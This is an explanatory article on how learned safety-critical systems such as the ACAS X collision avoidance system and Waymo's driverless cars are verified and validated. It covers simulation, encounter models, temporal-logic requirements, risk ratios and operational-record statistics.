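# Validating learned decision systems through simulation and operational track record

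## What has to be shown before a learned system makes safety-critical decisions

A learned decision system makes choices based on training or numerical optimisation rather than hand-written rules. Engineers now build such systems for jobs where a wrong choice can kill people, such as warning airline pilots of a collision or driving a car without a human driver. Before one enters service, someone must show that it meets its requirements. A requirement is a condition stated precisely enough for an observer to judge whether a run of the system passes or fails. It applies within the system's operating conditions (its "operational design domain"), which are the places, weather, traffic and uses for which the system is approved.

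Nobody can show that a learned system is perfectly safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety as a matter of degree. It considers a system safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of the harm it causes, is below the level society will tolerate.

Much of the evidence that ordinary software is safe comes from examining its code. Engineers write a specification for each component, trace the code back to it and run tools that search the code for faults. As the National Academies point out, the specification of a trained component is its set of training examples, and nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan, so this specification is always incomplete. Examining the code that runs a neural network (a program that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic) also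 reveals little, because the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, which engineers cannot inspect for gaps and errors.

Reading a system's numbers shows little about whether it is safe, even when each number has a plain meaning. In the collision avoidance system ACAS X, each number in a large table is the expected cost of giving pilots a particular instruction in a particular situation. An engineer can look up any entry, but whether it is a good one depends on what the aircraft, the pilots and the system do over the following half-minute, because each instruction changes the situation in which the system chooses the next. Looking for collisions therefore requires studying the closed loop, which is the system together with the world it acts on, followed over time.

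### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good main example because engineers have done the same job both ways. The system now in service, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), uses hand-written rules and is mandatory on large airliners worldwide. It queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft once a second. About 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

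*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory. TCAS first extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, and continues only if the time to closest approach and the projected separation are both small. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react and a fixed acceleration up to 1,500 feet per minute, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. Finally, it projects several strengths of manoeuvre in that direction and picks the mildest one that gives the required separation. In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and the required separation is 400 feet, so slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were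 200 feet higher, "climb".

Besides these steps, the system has many rules for handling noisy sensors and for deciding when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that changing any of these rules can have far-reaching and unpredictable effects on collision risk and on the number of alerts. An engineer can read hand-written rules one at a time, but this is less of an advantage than it seems, because the effects of changing a rule can be hard to predict.

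ACAS X, the intended successor, replaces most of the rules with a table of costs. The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next situation depends only on the present situation, the choice made and chance.

A state describes the encounter at one instant. In the version for airliners, it consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An action is either an advisory or no advisory. The transitions give the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. These probabilities account for an intruder that accelerates up or down at random and a pilot whose reaction time varies. Penalties express priorities, with a very large one for a near mid-air collision (two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally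 and 100 feet vertically) and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in every state by working backwards from the moment at which the aircraft would meet. The cost of each state at that moment is plain: large if the aircraft are at the same height, zero otherwise. For a state *s* one step earlier, the expected cost *Q* of an action *a* is its immediate cost *c* plus the average cost *V* of the states *s′* that may follow, weighted by their probabilities *P*:

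*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s′*), where *V*(*s*) is the smallest *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*.

Once every state at that step has its cost, the calculation moves back another step.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Height is divided into levels, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each second of advisory carries a penalty of 10. Without an advisory, the aircraft keeps its level relative to the intruder with probability 0.8 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.1 each. Under a climb advisory, it rises one level with probability 0.8, two levels with probability 0.1, and none with probability 0.1. A descend advisory has the same probabilities in the downward direction. With the aircraft at the same height and one second to go, doing nothing has an average penalty of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, while climbing has an average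 penalty of 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110. The calculation for two seconds out then uses the smaller figure, 110, as the penalty for that state. For aircraft at the same height, the results are as follows.

| Seconds to go | Cost of no advisory | Cost of climbing (or descending) | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | 110 | Advise |
| 2 | 90 | 29 | Advise |
| 3 | 25.4 | 21.8 | Advise |
| 4 | 19.8 | 21.8 | Wait |

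At four seconds, waiting is better, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own and there is still time to act if they don't. Nobody wrote a rule telling the system to wait. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) plots the best actions for a fuller, though still simplified, model and shows the same kind of delay when the intruder is at nearly the same altitude. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

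The real problem needs as many as 10 million states. In 2012 the optimisation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate of the state once a second. Because the sensors are noisy, the estimate is a set of weighted possible states. The system averages each action's costs in the table over these states and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. Designers also add some costs by hand at this stage, for example to suppress descend advisories close to the ground.

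The optimiser that produced the ACAS X databases worked from a probabilistic model and a list of penalties, both of which people chose and then tuned over many rounds of simulation. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes the databases as developed with machine learning, which can mislead readers into thinking the optimiser learned from recorded encounters. The resulting table is the best one for that model, but it may be poor where the model leaves something out. For example, the model used by Kochenderfer and colleagues did not include approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, and in simulations of those approaches ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third. Training in the usual sense came later, when researchers taught neural networks to copy the table in less memory, and these networks became an early test case for mathematical proof.

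The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a technical standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2020, but The Air Current reported in early 2026 that the agency had yet to certify a commercial unit. In a February letter, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates accidents, asked the FAA to require ACAS X on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The case for ACAS X therefore rests on evidence gathered before it enters regular service.

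Driverless cars, the second example, differ in almost every respect that matters for checking. A few variables describe an encounter between two aircraft, whereas a car works from camera, radar and laser data, and nobody has precisely defined what makes a patch of an image a pedestrian. A car also meets objects that its designers did not foresee. But cars accumulate experience quickly. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a crash record long enough to compare with that of human drivers.

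### Verification and validation

Verification is checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking whether it is fit for its real use, which includes whether the requirements were right. The National Academies describe the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system.

A system can pass verification and still have the wrong requirements. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington at a height of about 300 feet, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS alerted the crew to traffic about 19 seconds before impact but issued no resolution advisory (an instruction to climb or descend), because it withholds these below 1,000 feet. According to The Air Current, investigators found that TCAS had worked as intended, so there was no fault for verification to find. The NTSB instead asked the FAA to study whether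 the cut-off in the airliner version of ACAS X could safely be lowered. The designers of ACAS X had copied the cut-off from TCAS, so its optimised table would also have given the jet's crew no resolution advisory.

The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people, exposed a wrong assumption that pilots would follow advisories from TCAS, which both aircraft carried. TCAS told one crew to climb, but they descended on an air traffic controller's instruction, while the other crew followed its advisory to descend. TCAS can reverse an advisory during an encounter, but that decision lay with the equipment on the first crew's aircraft, which assumed the crew was climbing as advised. Its projection showed adequate separation until the last few seconds, so it did not reverse the advisories.

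TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would react to a climb advisory within five seconds and climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Kuchar and Drumm examined pilots' responses to climb advisories around Boston over eight months in 2005 and 2006, and found that only 13% matched this assumption. In 63% of cases the pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or more gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way, some of them probably because they could see the other aircraft. Finding this out required observing real flights, because comparing the TCAS code with its specification would not show how pilots respond.

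### What simulation, operation and proof can each answer

Simulation measures how often, and in what situations, the system fails in a model of the world. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation because these systems are often too complex for formal proof, and testing them in the real world during development can be too dangerous. The most common form is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many randomly drawn scenarios and counts the failures. Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory could simulate a million aircraft encounters in about three and a half hours using the certified TCAS code. The count is only as accurate as the simulated pilots, sensors and traffic. For example, a simulator whose pilots all responded as TCAS assumed would have hidden the Überlingen problem.

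The operational record, meaning the failures and the amount of use observed in real service, shows how often the system has failed. It requires no model of pilots or pedestrians. However, it accumulates only after the system enters service, and it describes the software, traffic and weather of that period. Some questions still cannot be answered without it. The National Academies observe that a car's ability to recognise unfamiliar objects depends on the assumption that the unfamiliar objects in the test data resemble those the car will meet later, and that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

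Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a property holds in every case covered by a stated model. Katz and colleagues give an example for the neural-network copies of ACAS X, where the network must always advise an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below. Even a billion simulated encounters could miss the one combination of heights and speeds that breaks such a property, whereas a proof covers every combination in the model. But a proof does not give a failure rate, and it does not extend to a pilot or a sensor that behaves outside the model.

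### Failure rate, exposure and confidence

A failure rate is the probability of a failure per unit of use, such as a mile, a flight hour or a task. Calculating it requires both a count of failures and the exposure, which is the amount of use during which they occurred. The same calculation applies to events that are not failures, such as the resolution advisories recorded by Kuchar and Drumm's monitoring programme. The programme recorded 1,725 advisories in roughly 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. The rate also depends on operating conditions, and in European airspace around airports it was typically about a tenth as high.

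A rate estimated from limited use is uncertain, and a confidence level expresses how far to trust it. If a method gives an upper limit at 95% confidence, then over many repetitions of the same kind of test, the limit would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. Katz and colleagues report that the team developing ACAS X for airliners flew 279 scripted encounters to check the simulation and find faults in the design. The team chose encounters in which the aircraft stayed safely apart throughout, so the flights support no failure rate. Even if the encounters had been random draws from real traffic and all had ended safely, they would have supported only the claim that the system fails in fewer than one encounter in 93, at 95% confidence. A system that failed in one encounter out of 93 would still get through 279 in a row without failing about one time in twenty, since (1 − 1/93)²⁷⁹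 ≈ 0.05.

Aviation's targets are far beyond such numbers. According to Katz and colleagues, airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year. By the same arithmetic, showing from the operational record alone that a new system does no worse would take nearly two billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

These calculations hold only for independent trials, where the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next. A thousand identical replays of an encounter in a simulator, with no random element, count as one trial. Independence also matters when the National Academies compare the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion expected of critical subsystems. The first rate is per image and the second is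 per hour of operation, and there is no simple way to convert between them. A car's camera takes many images of the same pedestrian. If the errors were independent, a 5% chance of missing the pedestrian in one image would become a chance of about one in three million of missing them in five images in a row. But if the error is caused by a dark coat against a dark wall, the car may miss the pedestrian in all five.

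## Turning a safety goal into requirements that can be tested

To test a simulated flight against the goal "avoid collisions", evaluators must first decide how close is too close and how much disruption to normal flying is acceptable. Aviation's standard for "too close" is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A simulator can count these events by treating each aircraft as a point, without the data on shape and orientation it would need to count actual collisions.

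Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision. If a system has 20 near mid-air collisions in a million simulated encounters, engineers would expect fewer than two collisions. But a system that prevented only the passes at 400 feet would reduce the number of near mid-air collisions without preventing any actual collisions. The dimensions used to define a near mid-air collision suit crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

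The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If a set of simulated encounters produces 2,000 near mid-air collisions without the system and 30 with it, the risk ratio is 1.5%. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports risk ratios of 1.48% for ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS, based on millions of simulated encounters. It also separates the near mid-air collisions that the system failed to prevent from those that its advisories caused, which account for 0.81 of the 1.48 percentage points for ACAS X. Engineers usually study the second group more closely because the aircraft would have passed safely with no advisory.

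A risk ratio also depends on assumptions about the encounter. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 12.5%) when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (about 1.6%) when both carry it and both crews respond to their advisories. A requirement that limits the risk ratio therefore has to state which aircraft carry the system and how their pilots behave.

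### Limiting needless alerts

A collision avoidance system judged only on its risk ratio would alert almost constantly. Rosenkrans (2014) reports in *ACAS X* that Michael Castle, an engineer who worked on the system for the FAA, told a safety forum that constant alerts would in theory keep aircraft apart. The worked example in the previous section shows why. If the penalty for an advisory falls from 10 to zero, climbing has a lower average penalty than waiting at every step when the aircraft are at the same height. With four seconds to go, the average penalty is 0.8 for waiting and 0.1 for climbing, so the system would advise a climb without waiting to see whether the aircraft drift apart.

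Pilots would soon stop trusting such a system. Even with TCAS, more than 80% of alerts occur when the aircraft are intentionally and safely separated, according to Rosenkrans. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that if aircraft flew closer together, as planners intended, TCAS would alert too often to be useful.

Holland and colleagues therefore measured several kinds of unwanted alert as well as the risk ratio. They counted alerts in encounters that posed no danger, alerts that forced a climb or descent, and reversals, in which the system tells a pilot to climb and then to descend, or vice versa. They also counted advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to follow because doing so means flying towards that aircraft. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

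The team estimated the risk ratio with an encounter model, which is a probability distribution fitted to recorded traffic. They measured unwanted alerts mainly by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters. These recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they may under-represent encounters in which only ACAS X would alert.

### Writing a requirement in temporal logic

Before a program can count failures over many runs, it has to judge each run. Engineers often write the test in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Corso and colleagues give a formula for the absence of a near mid-air collision. With *h* for horizontal separation and *v* for vertical separation, both in feet, it is equivalent to:

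□ (*h* ≥ 500 ∨ *v* ≥ 100)

The symbol □ means "at all times" and ∨ means "or". Another operator, "eventually", can express a requirement such as reaching a destination within 100 seconds.

A formula gives only a pass or a fail, but engineers also want to know how near a run came to failing. Robustness is the margin by which a run satisfies the formula, and it is negative if the run fails. For an "or", it is the larger of the two margins, because satisfying either condition is enough. For "at all times", it is the smallest margin at any moment. Dividing each margin by its own limit puts the two distances on a common scale:

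robustness = the minimum over time of max( (*h* − 500)/500, (*v* − 100)/100 )

In the following invented run, two aircraft converge while one of them climbs, and the simulator records their positions every two seconds.

| Time (s) | *h* (ft) | *v* (ft) | Horizontal margin | Vertical margin | Larger margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 900 | 20 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 750 | 60 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
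| 4 | 600 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 450 | 140 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 300 | 180 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.2, so the run passes with a robustness of 0.2. If the climb began four seconds later, both margins would be negative at six seconds and the run would fail.

If the delay were two seconds, the run would pass at every recorded moment, because the aircraft would be exactly 100 feet apart vertically at six seconds. But half a second earlier, they would be about 488 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically, which is a near mid-air collision. A testable requirement therefore needs a recording interval short enough to catch such moments.

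Scaling can change which of two runs looks worse. Suppose that two aircraft come closest to breaking the limits in one run when they pass 560 feet apart at the same height, and in another run when one passes 150 feet directly above the other. Without scaling, the margins are 60 and 50 feet, so the second run looks slightly worse, but scaling changes them to 0.12 and 0.5, which makes the first look much worse. Corso and colleagues note that the quantity with the larger numbers can dominate robustness, and that scaling requires knowing the range of each quantity, which engineers may not know in advance. Dividing by the limits avoids that problem here, but engineers are still choosing to treat 50 feet of height as equal to 250 feet of horizontal distance.

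### Choosing how safe the system must be

Once a program can judge each run, someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two options in ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving. A developer can set an upper limit on how often a hazardous behaviour occurs, such as less than once in a given number of hours, or require the system to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

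Regulators can use an absolute limit to work out the total risk from a fleet, and the limit does not change when human drivers get better or worse, but choosing the number is difficult. When developers must balance safety against cost or other aspects of performance, *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes comparing the likelihood and severity of failures with criteria for tolerable risk.

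Regulators of driverless cars have tended to use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds this in both the European Union's rules and UN Regulation 157, but only the EU rules tie the comparison to the system's operating conditions. Those conditions matter because human crash rates vary from place to place. Using benchmarks from police data, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, on the kinds of street where its cars drive. A driverless car with four such crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average human driver in San Francisco but about twice as often as the average in Phoenix.

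Comparing the cars with the average human driver addresses a practical question, whether fewer people would be hurt if the cars replaced human drivers. The objection is that the average includes drunk, drowsy and reckless drivers. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes human crash data hard to translate into a target. It proposes a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", who, unlike any real driver, is always sober and always looking at the danger.

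NIEON consists of a model of response time and a model of braking and swerving. People react faster to a sudden danger than to one that builds up slowly, so NIEON's response time is a straight-line function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold. Some earlier reference drivers used a fixed reaction time instead. The line is fitted to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering the line's intercept, which shortens every response by the same amount. At 30 miles per hour, a car that responds 0.2 seconds sooner travels about 9 feet less before braking begins. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

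Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's software with NIEON in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 cases where another road user's surprising action required an urgent response, the software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, against 84% for NIEON. A difference of two collisions in 16 cases is weak evidence that the software avoids more collisions. But NIEON was a demanding benchmark, because the researchers simulated braking, swerving left and swerving right and used whichever turned out best, while a human driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

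The NIEON comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. The model driver starts with the same speed and position as Waymo's car, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the car avoids dangerous situations in the first place. It also can't detect excessive caution. If the car crept along at 10 miles per hour, the model driver would start at that speed too. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that an overcautious reference driver would make a car less useful as transport, a problem similar to needless alerts. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise simulated tests for focusing on collision avoidance and neglecting overall driving quality.

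A broader reference driver might help. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes that existing models follow hand-written rules and handle interactions among only one to three road users. It proposes learning a reference driver from a large set of human driving data, but this reference driver would also need to be validated because it would be a learned system.

The remaining option is to require the system to pass several criteria at once. Waymo's collision avoidance test groups scenarios by type of conflict and by whether they involve another vehicle or a pedestrian or cyclist. In every group, the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries. Suppose the software has 5 collisions to NIEON's 15 in vehicle scenarios, and 6 to NIEON's 2 in pedestrian scenarios. It has fewer collisions overall, 11 to 17, but fails the test because it does worse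 in the pedestrian scenarios.

Passing the test in every group does not establish a crash rate, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the test as one of several the company uses, alongside checks of ordinary driving and of behaviour when equipment fails.

Using many criteria makes it harder for a good average to hide a weakness, but it also makes it likely that a better system will fail at least one. After tuning, ACAS X beat TCAS on nearly every measure that Holland and colleagues report, but it strengthened its advisories 6% more often because it began with the mildest advisory that seemed safe and strengthened it only if needed. TCAS often began with a disruptive one. Under a literal reading of the rule that ACAS X must match TCAS on every measure, this would be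 a failure, although pilots might well prefer the new behaviour.

### When the training objective differs from the requirement

Optimisation needs a single number to minimise, but requirements rarely come in that form. In ACAS X, the number is the total expected cost. Castle's example gives a near mid-air collision a cost of 1 and an alert a cost of 0.01. With those costs, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. But the requirement limits how often pilots receive alerts over a year of traffic, and engineers can't work out that frequency from the cost of an alert. They have to produce the table, simulate it and count the alerts.

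In Holland and colleagues' tuning programme, the first version of ACAS X was already substantially safer than TCAS by risk ratio, but it issued nearly five times as many reversals and 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The optimiser was working correctly, but reversals carried so low a penalty that it could change direction whenever the estimated situation changed.

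The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. Over fifteen months and nine versions, they repeatedly adjusted this and other penalties and simulated the result. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS and 53% fewer crossing advisories. A low penalty score from the optimiser is no evidence that a system meets its requirements, so engineers have to measure each requirement separately on the finished system.

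### When nobody can write the full specification

Some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, have no precise definition to test against. For these, engineers set requirements on things they can check, starting with the data. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guide to assuring machine-learning components, requires test data to cover the defined operating conditions and be separate from the training data.

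Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo checked the coverage of its test scenarios before starting driverless service in San Francisco. Waymo compared traffic there with its existing scenarios from Chandler. People on scooters and skateboards, who look like pedestrians but can move much faster, were eight to nine times as common in San Francisco. The existing scenarios covered riders travelling along the road or over a crosswalk but had little coverage of riders who suddenly left a crosswalk, so Waymo added some. Such checks can find only the gaps that someone thinks to look for, and good coverage doesn't guarantee good performance.

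Engineers can also set requirements on a subsystem by working backwards from what the whole vehicle must do. Suppose a car travels at 30 miles per hour, or 44 feet per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 20 feet per second every second. It covers 22 feet before braking and about 48 feet while braking, so its detector must report a pedestrian in its path at least 70 feet away. Katz and colleagues recommend deriving requirements this way for the cameras and radars that detect aircraft without transponders. Engineers can test a detector against such a requirement without driving the car, but they still need people to label which images contain a pedestrian.

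A requirement on the whole system avoids the need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Corso and colleagues give the example that the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians, which an observer can judge from the positions of the car and the person. Waymo's collision avoidance test takes this approach and runs the car's perception software on recorded or simulated sensor data. A failure to recognise someone therefore counts against the software if it leads to a collision, but a brief error that has no effect does not. Engineers usually need the narrower requirements as well, because they can't determine from a collision alone whether the detector, the prediction of the pedestrian's path or the braking was at fault.

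## Building the simulated world and checking it against the real one

Before engineers can judge simulated runs against a requirement, they have to simulate the traffic, the sensors and the people. For aircraft collision avoidance, they generate the traffic by fitting an encounter model to recorded flights and sampling pairs of aircraft that are about to pass close to each other. Recordings alone don't contain enough cases, because near mid-air collisions are rare and a test may need millions of encounters.

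### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a model of aircraft encounters built from nine months of US radar data. The tracks came from more than 120 radars and covered about 24 million flight hours. A program searched them for pairs of aircraft that a system like TCAS would treat as threats to each other, and found 5.2 million candidates. Stricter checks on geometry and track quality cut these to 943,386.

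The team then dropped pairs in which both aircraft were flying by sight without a controller's help, because those belong in a separate model. It also dropped 125,003 pairs in formation, 10,940 on approach to parallel runways and 51,984 in special-use airspace, because these aircraft were probably close together on purpose. That left 411,867 encounters.

Sixteen variables describe each encounter, including the altitude band, the class of airspace, each aircraft's speed, and the horizontal and vertical distances at closest approach. The team used a Bayesian network, which gives each variable its own small table of probabilities that depend on only a few of the other variables. A single table covering every combination would have had far too many entries to fill from the data. The class of airspace, for example, depends only on the altitude band. Of the 197,960 encounters between 1,000 and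 3,000 feet above the ground, 22,504 were in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The program adds one to the count for each of the four classes, so it draws Class B with probability 22,505/197,964, or 11.4%. Adding one gives a nonzero probability even to cases that never occurred in the nine months of data.

For each second of the encounter, a second network, called a dynamic Bayesian network, draws the aircraft's next vertical speeds and turn rates from probabilities that depend on the present ones. Earlier models were much simpler. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) compares its own model with the first one, which the US research organisation MITRE built in 1984 using data from 12 radar sites. That model varied only vertical motion. Later models added turns but allowed only one manoeuvre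 in each dimension, whereas aircraft on radar often made several.

To create an encounter, the program randomly samples the airspace, the starting speeds and manoeuvres, and the distance and angle at which the aircraft will pass. It then samples the manoeuvres second by second, usually for 50 seconds, and computes each flight path separately. Finally, it shifts and rotates the paths so that the aircraft pass at the chosen distance and angle after 40 seconds. The simulator runs the encounter with and without the collision avoidance system, which gives the two probabilities in the risk ratio.

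The simulation will never include an encounter that the filters removed. The team discarded encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground, so a test using this model could not have included one like the January 2025 collision near Washington. The recordings also contain the effects of TCAS, because some pilots were already responding to its advisories. The team couldn't tell which pilots were responding, but expected little bias because US pilots had a fairly low response rate.

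### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

Air traffic controllers often notice a conflict and instruct one of the pilots before any collision avoidance system alerts, so one aircraft's path depends on the other's. Engineers call these encounters correlated, and the 2008 model preserves the dependence by drawing both flight paths from one joint distribution.

In an uncorrelated encounter, no controller intervenes and the two aircraft come close by chance. The program can sample each path independently, so Kochenderfer and colleagues could fit their uncorrelated models to tracks of single aircraft without needing recorded encounters.

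Aircraft without transponders are harder to model, because radar shows their position but not their altitude. The team modelled many of them on small aircraft that fly by sight and do carry transponders. Gliders and balloons fly too differently, so the team modelled them from satellite-navigation tracks.

### Simulated traffic for driverless cars

A driving simulator has to reproduce what the car's cameras, radars and lasers record, as well as the movements of people who react to the car within a second or two. The simplest approach is to replay a recorded drive, which provides real sensor data and real behaviour. But the recorded people can't respond to new software. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, a recorded vehicle behind it continues as before, and the simulator may report a collision that a real driver would have avoided. Replay can also hide failures. A pedestrian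 who stepped back because the original car was approaching fast will step back again, even if the new software drives so slowly that a real pedestrian would have walked out.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use replay, which takes fewer resources, to help choose which scenarios to run in closed loop. They warn that a failure in replay may be an artefact of the replay itself, and that a scenario may look safe in replay but still produce a severe failure.

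Reactive simulated road users brake, yield and change lanes in response to the car, following either hand-written rules or a model trained on recorded driving. Engineers have to validate their behavior too, because almost any driving software would look safe if every simulated driver yielded in time.

A learned world model generates the sensor data as well. It is a neural network trained to predict what the sensors will record next from their earlier recordings and the car's actions. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces matching camera and laser data. Engineers can use it to create scenes that the company's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado, but they also have the fewest real recordings of these scenes to compare with the output.

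For more ordinary scenes, engineers can compare the software's errors on real and artificial versions of the same drive. In one test, Parashar and colleagues pair KITTI, a set of recorded drives, with a computer-generated copy. If the software misses the same vehicles in both versions, that is better evidence that the simulator matches reality than images that look realistic to people.

### Checking the simulation against radar and flights

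An encounter model should reproduce the statistics used to fit it, so agreement on those is weak evidence that it is realistic. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore compared features that the model doesn't represent directly. The aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of recorded encounters and in 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft closed very slowly, which are difficult for TCAS, made up 0.34% of the recorded set and 0.56% of the simulated one. The team concluded that the model was realistic, which is reasonable for common events, but differences of this size matter much more when the failures being studied are very rare.

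Radar data can't confirm that the simulated sensors, avionics and pilots are accurate, so engineers also test the system in flight. They can then put the flown paths into the simulator and compare its advisories, second by second, with those the crew received. Katz and colleagues report that the 279 scripted ACAS X encounters led the team to update its simulation tools, exposed several performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts. But because the aircraft always stayed safely apart, the flights didn't check the simulator in the more dangerous encounters that matter most.

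Airline pilots later flew with ACAS X across the United States for nine months, in unscripted encounters. The flights showed that changes were needed to the software that tracks other aircraft and to the logic for traffic alerts, which warn of nearby aircraft without recommending a manoeuvre. A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s had led engineers to raise the altitude below which it stays silent.

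### Sensor errors and pilots who respond differently

Validation studies of collision avoidance systems have mostly simulated each encounter once, with perfect sensors and standard pilots, who respond 5 seconds after the first advisory and 2.5 seconds after any later one. Engineers then adjust the results for altimeter errors and for pilots who don't respond. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) compared this approach with Monte Carlo simulation, running each encounter 20 times with random sensor errors and, in some tests, random variation in pilot behavior.

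The table gives results for 50,000 encounters that combined turns with changes in vertical speed. In each encounter, both aircraft carried the same collision avoidance system. Without a system, all of the encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision.

| What the simulation included | TCAS: near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | ACAS X: near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters |
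| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect sensors, standard pilots | 31 | 20 |
| Sensor errors, standard pilots | 39 | 34 |
| Sensor errors, pilots always respond but vary in speed and strength | 46 | 49 |
| As above, but each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory and usually follows a later one | 76 | 95 |
| As above, but a pilot who ignores the first advisory ignores all of them | 195 | 211 |

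With perfect sensors and standard pilots, ACAS X had 38% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. Sensor errors cut this advantage to 13%, and variation in how quickly and strongly pilots responded turned it into a 6% disadvantage. Stroeve calculated error margins as if all million runs were independent, but each encounter supplied 20 of them, so the true margins are wider and the 6% figure is less certain than it looks. In encounters with turns but no changes in vertical speed, ACAS X did better than TCAS under all three models of pilot variation.

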